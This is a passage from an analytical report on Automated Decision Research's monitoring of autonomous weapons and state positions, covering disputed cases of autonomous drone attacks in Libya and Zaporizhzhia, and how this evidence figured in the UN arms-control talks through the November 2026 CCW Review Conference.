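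There was physical evidence in this case. The Insider reported that Ukrainian experts had found small Nvidia computers in other Russian drones that had no antenna for remote control. Unencrypted data on a module included images of the terrain and code listing the types of object the system could recognise and attack. Nvidia confirmed the make of the computer from photographs, although this does not show what software was running. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) notes that reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, but that the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

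If the Ukrainian account is right, this attack also meets ADR's definition, though only just. A person chose the petrol station, and the sensors were to select the tank. The three victims died because the drone missed the tank, not because the software selected them.

### Testing the verdict

"The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told Vincent. UNIDIR agreed that observers on the ground could not have told the difference, and warned that even examining the inside of a weapon will not always show what it can do. The lack of an antenna would show that no one could have approved a drone's attack by radio, but a Kargu has a radio link, and its wreckage would not show whether anyone was using the link.

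Investigators would need records of the specific flight to settle a Kargu case. The mission file might show whether the crew had entered a location, marked an object or loaded a general target profile. Logs from the drone and its ground station might show when the link was working, what commands the operator sent, and what the software had detected before the dive. Testimony from the crew could help investigators interpret these records. But the drone destroys itself in the attack, and the army that launched it controls most of the remaining evidence.

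A lack of verified reports is therefore weak evidence that no autonomous attack has taken place. Outsiders might not have been able to verify a single attack even if there had been dozens. ADR's verdict on Libya is right about the evidence, but it leaves open whether a Kargu-2 chose its own target.

The verdict is also hard to reconcile with ADR's definition, which includes older sensor-triggered weapons. The ICRC told governments in August 2021 that armed forces already used autonomous weapons, mostly against certain military objects, under close supervision and away from civilians.

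The wording of the 2023 review supports the narrower reading, that the verdict concerns only newer, mobile weapons. ADR mentioned the autonomous functions that manufacturers claimed for "the systems mentioned below", such as the KUB, then wrote that there were no verified reports of "such systems" attacking autonomously. The FAQ lacks that context, so its wording is easier to criticize.

Even the narrow conclusion that there are no verified cases now needs revisiting. If a reliable news report is enough to verify a case, the Zaporizhzhia investigation comes close, and anyone who still holds that conclusion should explain why the investigation falls short. They could fairly cite the missing wreckage or the reliance on Ukrainian officials for much of the account.

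### The dispute over the "first" attack

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against autonomous weapons, takes the opposite view. Its *Real-Life Technologies that Prove Autonomous Weapons are Already Here* calls the Libya attack, "as far as we know", the first documented case of an autonomous weapon in a real military operation. The institute attributes to the UN the claim that no known human was "in the loop", but this goes beyond what the Panel wrote. It also reports that a Kargu-2 recovered from the attack was found to have autonomous targeting and facial recognition. Recovered hardware might show that a drone had these functions, but not, by itself, that the crew used them. The UN report contains only an allegation, which is not enough to make Libya a documented case.

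Other writers think looking for a first case is a mistake. Vincent found that many experts would not have considered an autonomous attack in Libya news, because the radar-hunting Harpy dates from the 1980s. Elke Schwarz, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, urged people to stop arguing about definitions and ask what these weapons do and how they do it. UNIDIR considered it a waste of time to debate whether the Kargus were truly autonomous, since many more weapons will be just as hard to classify.

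Marton shows how much each claim of a "first" depends on its qualifications. He disputed the 2026 headlines about the Bakhmut test because Ukraine had reportedly used similar drones against vehicles in 2023, possibly with soldiers inside. In his view, the test was new because the drones targeted people directly. Zaporizhzhia then became another "first", for civilian deaths from a Russian drone.

The critics are mostly right. A verified first case would still disprove the idea that autonomous attacks have yet to happen, but it would show little about how dangerous a particular weapon is. To the people near the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, whether the attack was the first mattered less than the fact that someone had sent a drone to look for propane tanks in a city and could not call it back.

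## How the research reaches the UN talks in Geneva

ADR's work on weapons matters to the campaign mainly because of the talks in Geneva, where governments have debated autonomous weapons since 2013. There is good evidence that the campaign passes ADR's research on governments to diplomats, but very little that it does the same with ADR's research on weapons.

### Events and papers for diplomats

ADR presented its work to diplomats at a lunchtime event on 18 May 2023, during a session of the GGE. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the team would introduce its state positions monitor, weekly news briefings and recent publications. UNODA did not list the weapons monitor, although ADR launched it that year. It may still have come up, but ADR evidently presented itself mainly as a source of information about governments.

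According to Stop Killer Robots, the team also addressed the Permanent Council of the Organization of American States in 2023 and took part in two events at the UN General Assembly. These appearances gave the team access to diplomats, but they may not have changed anyone's mind.

Stop Killer Robots' *Convergences in state positions on human control*, a 2023 paper by ADR, was more obviously useful to negotiators. It argued that governments agree on much, although their terms for the control they want ("meaningful", "sufficient" or "appropriate") could easily be mistaken for different policies. It also examined three areas of agreement that could provide "technical underpinnings" for rules. The campaign's *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia* (2022) had similarly reported that rival proposals all treated limits on time, area and target profile as important for control.

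The campaign has since built much of its case on this idea. After the General Assembly's 2025 vote, Stop Killer Robots argued that the common ground was now enough to start treaty negotiations. The claim has some independent support. Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, found that the gap between governments had narrowed by 2022, though they still disagreed about whether new binding law was needed.

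Governments can agree on what control involves and still disagree about who sets the standard. Stop Killer Robots reported in *States make progress on policy at UN discussions* (2023) that Russia's 2023 proposal recognised the need for limits on targets, duration and area, but left each state to decide its own standards of control.

### Counting governments

The Stop Killer Robots campaign uses the state positions monitor. Its August 2026 briefing for governments linked to the monitor for the total of 130 supportive countries. The briefing's statement about Ukraine linked to a newspaper article rather than to ADR's weapons catalogue.

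The monitor's main total has barely changed recently. *The Political Landscape* (2025), an online guide to national positions, gave ADR's April 2025 figures as 129 countries in favour, 12 against and 54 undecided. Fleck (2026), in *Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons*, misread the total by describing the supporters as backing a "ban". ADR counts support for a binding instrument, which could consist largely of regulations.

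In September 2026, Automated Decision Research (ADR) published a more specific count of 76 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft text. There were 46 at the end of 2025, most from a joint statement that Brazil read out. Another 26 joined in March 2026 and four more at the final session, which began on 31 August. ADR included group statements, such as one by the African Group, so a single speech could add many countries. A government that has only joined a group statement may be less committed than one that has spoken for itself. ADR acknowledges that the states were endorsing slightly different versions of the text and that some have not explicitly backed a legal instrument.

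Of the 76 states on ADR's list, 70 are parties to the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a new protocol, and the UN convenes a negotiating conference if a majority of the parties agree, which currently means at least 65. In its briefing, the campaign offered this as an option if governments could not agree on a mandate by consensus. ADR's list gives a rough idea of whether such a proposal would succeed, but the 70 parties exceed the required majority by only five, and a government that favours negotiations may not want to force them on Russia and the United States.

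### The campaign's statements

The Libya story gave the campaign an obvious example to use in Geneva, and the campaign named the Kargu-2 in its public response to the UN report. Yet Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the informal discussions on autonomous weapon systems* (2021), delivered on 29 June, about a month after the story spread, does not mention the drone or Libya. The campaign asked for the combination of prohibitions and positive obligations that it still supports. ADR had not yet published its first paper, so the policy cannot have come from ADR's findings about weapons.

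The table lists one later statement from each year. The entries for 2022 and 2023 are based on the campaign's summaries of what it told the GGE.

| GGE session | Mention of ADR | Named weapon | Battlefield use |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | None in the summary | None in the summary | Only a general reference to rising conflict |
| March 2023 | None in the summary, which gives a count of "80+ states" | None in the summary | None in the summary |
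| August 2024 | None | None | Reports from Ukraine of drones whose makers claim they can select and engage targets automatically |
| September 2025 | None | None | None |
| March 2026 | None | None | None |

The campaign probably took its counts of supportive states from ADR, since keeping them is ADR's job. A link to ADR's research on weapons is harder to find. The best evidence is the campaign's August 2024 statement, which, like ADR's 2023 review, described the use as only reported and the autonomy as the manufacturers' claim (Stop Killer Robots, 2024). The similarity suggests that the campaign had consulted its researchers, but the statement cited no source.

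In the same statement, the campaign warned that it would be "utterly unacceptable" for governments to return in coming years "amid reports of harm from autonomous weapons systems" without having started negotiations. This wording places such reports in the future, which is hard to reconcile with the campaign's announcement about Libya three years earlier.

In November 2024, Stop Killer Robots (2024) told the convention's parties, without the earlier qualifications, that "weapons with concerning levels of autonomy are now being used in conflict". This is defensible because the phrase is vague enough to include drones that wait for an operator's approval, but many delegates would have understood it to mean that autonomous attacks had begun. At a UN meeting in New York in May 2025, Stop Killer Robots (2025) used almost the same phrase about Gaza and Ukraine but restored the word "reported".

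The campaign was less careful in its news articles. Stop Killer Robots' *States adopt vacuous CCW report on killer robots* (2022) referred to "mounting evidence" that autonomous weapons were in use in current conflicts, but did not give any. A year later, the campaign's research team had found no verified reports of such use.

From 2025 the Geneva statements are mostly about drafting. Stop Killer Robots' *Box I* (2025) asks governments to keep a broad description of autonomous weapons and leave a formal definition until treaty negotiations. The campaign's *Box IV* (2026) asks them to delete the word "significant" from one paragraph. Delegates were working through the chair's draft box by box, and a report on one drone would have had no obvious place in that discussion.

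### Uncertainty as a reason for rules

Stop Killer Robots (2024) told the GGE in March of that year that "the lack of clarity around the capabilities of weapons systems", along with the trend towards autonomy, showed why new law was needed. By this argument, ADR's inability to find out what the Kargu-2 can do is itself a reason for a treaty.

The argument is strongest when the people using the weapon are themselves uncertain what it will hit. The International Committee of the Red Cross warned in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users "likely will not know who or what will be struck". The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from military targets and to weigh the harm an attack may do to civilians. Someone who can't predict what a weapon will hit can't do either properly. The limits the campaign proposes would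 make the weapon's effects easier to predict.

ADR's difficulties with the Kargu are different, because STM and the drone's crew may know exactly how it works even if outsiders do not. Greater openness about weapons would address this problem more directly than a treaty on their use. Secrecy would also make a treaty hard to enforce, because outsiders could not easily tell whether a Kargu's owner had broken the rules.

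Some of the campaign's other arguments don't depend on battlefield evidence. Stop Killer Robots (2025) told the GGE in March of that year that there is no stable target profile for a combatant, because whether someone is a combatant depends on context, and a soldier may be wounded or surrendering. A year later it argued that "realistic simulations" can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave. If these claims are right, they apply to any weapon of the relevant type, regardless of what happened in Libya.

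Opponents of a treaty can argue that unverified incidents are a weak basis for new law, and that existing law already covers these weapons. In practice they have relied mostly on the second argument. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that most of the convention's parties wanted a new legal instrument, while a minority pointed to existing humanitarian law. The United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom proposed non-binding principles in 2022 and based their 2023 proposal on existing legal principles.

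The objection about evidence is fair against the campaign's looser statements about current wars, but it has less force against a treaty meant to prevent harm. The CCW's parties banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 without waiting for armies to use them.

Governments broadly accept that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about what it requires. The Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict made this point in the programme for another side event in May 2023, noting that states disagree even about what an attacker must know or intend before an attack on civilians breaks the law. The International Committee of the Red Cross likewise concluded in *Autonomous weapons* (2023) that the non-binding structure the GGE had produced could be a basis for new rules, but that more specific and practical rules were needed.

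This is a convincing case for clearer rules, but a detailed, non-binding code of practice could also clarify the law. The campaign answered this point in June 2021, saying that governments had already tried guiding principles and political declarations. Whether a treaty would do better depends partly on which states joined it, since those most opposed to binding rules include major developers of these weapons.

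### Turkey's position

Turkey, where the Kargu is made, has a stake in the talks, and Human Rights Watch lists it among the countries investing in autonomous weapons. But it is not among the 12 states that ADR recorded as opposing a binding instrument, according to Fleck. It also did not sign any of the six working papers UNODA lists for the 2023 sessions. Those papers came from Russia, the US-led group and supporters of a treaty.

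Turkey nevertheless takes an active part in the discussions. Automated Decision Research (ADR) put it among the 26 countries that spoke most often at the March 2026 session, with between five and nine statements. ADR counted 13 of them as supporters of a legal instrument, eight as non-supporters and five as undeclared. All eight non-supporters are on Fleck's list of 12 opponents and Turkey is not, so Turkey is either a supporter or undeclared. It is more likely undeclared because it did not sign the treaty supporters' papers, although many supporters did not sign them either.

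Turkey might not have much to lose from the treaty the campaign wants. If STM is right that the Kargu cannot attack autonomously, the treaty would not affect how Turkey uses the drone now. Turkey would have more to lose if STM is wrong, or if the country wants to be able to add an autonomous mode later.

### The decisions of autumn 2026

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair in a United Nations transcript (2026). The meeting ran past midnight, and Human Rights Watch called the result "significantly watered down".

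On 29 October, the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons for the fourth year in a row. The resolution received 163 votes in favour, up from 156 in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. ADR counts 130 states that want a binding instrument, so at least 33 governments voted for the resolution without having endorsed a treaty.

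The CCW's Review Conference, which had to decide what would follow the GGE, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on new rules. Partway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported a clear majority for binding law. Russia and the United States still had to agree because the conference decided by consensus.

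The proposal grew weaker as the week went on. Løvold (2026) traced the changes almost hour by hour in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. The original plan was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main parts were in square brackets, which usually means delegates have not agreed on them, and a heavily qualified sentence suggested that the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law. By Friday night, the "protocol" had become an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

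At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, delegates were considering a promise to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 a.m. the text no longer included either. On 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028.

The parties did not adopt a mandate for a binding treaty. The instrument could still become one, but only if every party later agrees. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms the main outcome and quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

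Evidence about particular weapons seems to have had almost no effect on this result. In both accounts, governments argued about the form of the instrument and how far it would go beyond existing law. Neither account mentions the Kargu-2 or describes a dispute over whether anyone had used an autonomous weapon. The last stage was held in private, so delegates may have raised examples that nobody reported. But Russia's head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, and a verified attack would probably not have changed that.

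Campaigners talked about the battlefield mainly to argue that time was short. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, said after the decision that armed forces were deploying "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle". Her phrase combines autonomous weapons with target-recommendation software, which the campaign elsewhere treats separately. The Associated Press attributed to activists the narrower claim that drones that can strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones, but armies have not yet adopted them widely.
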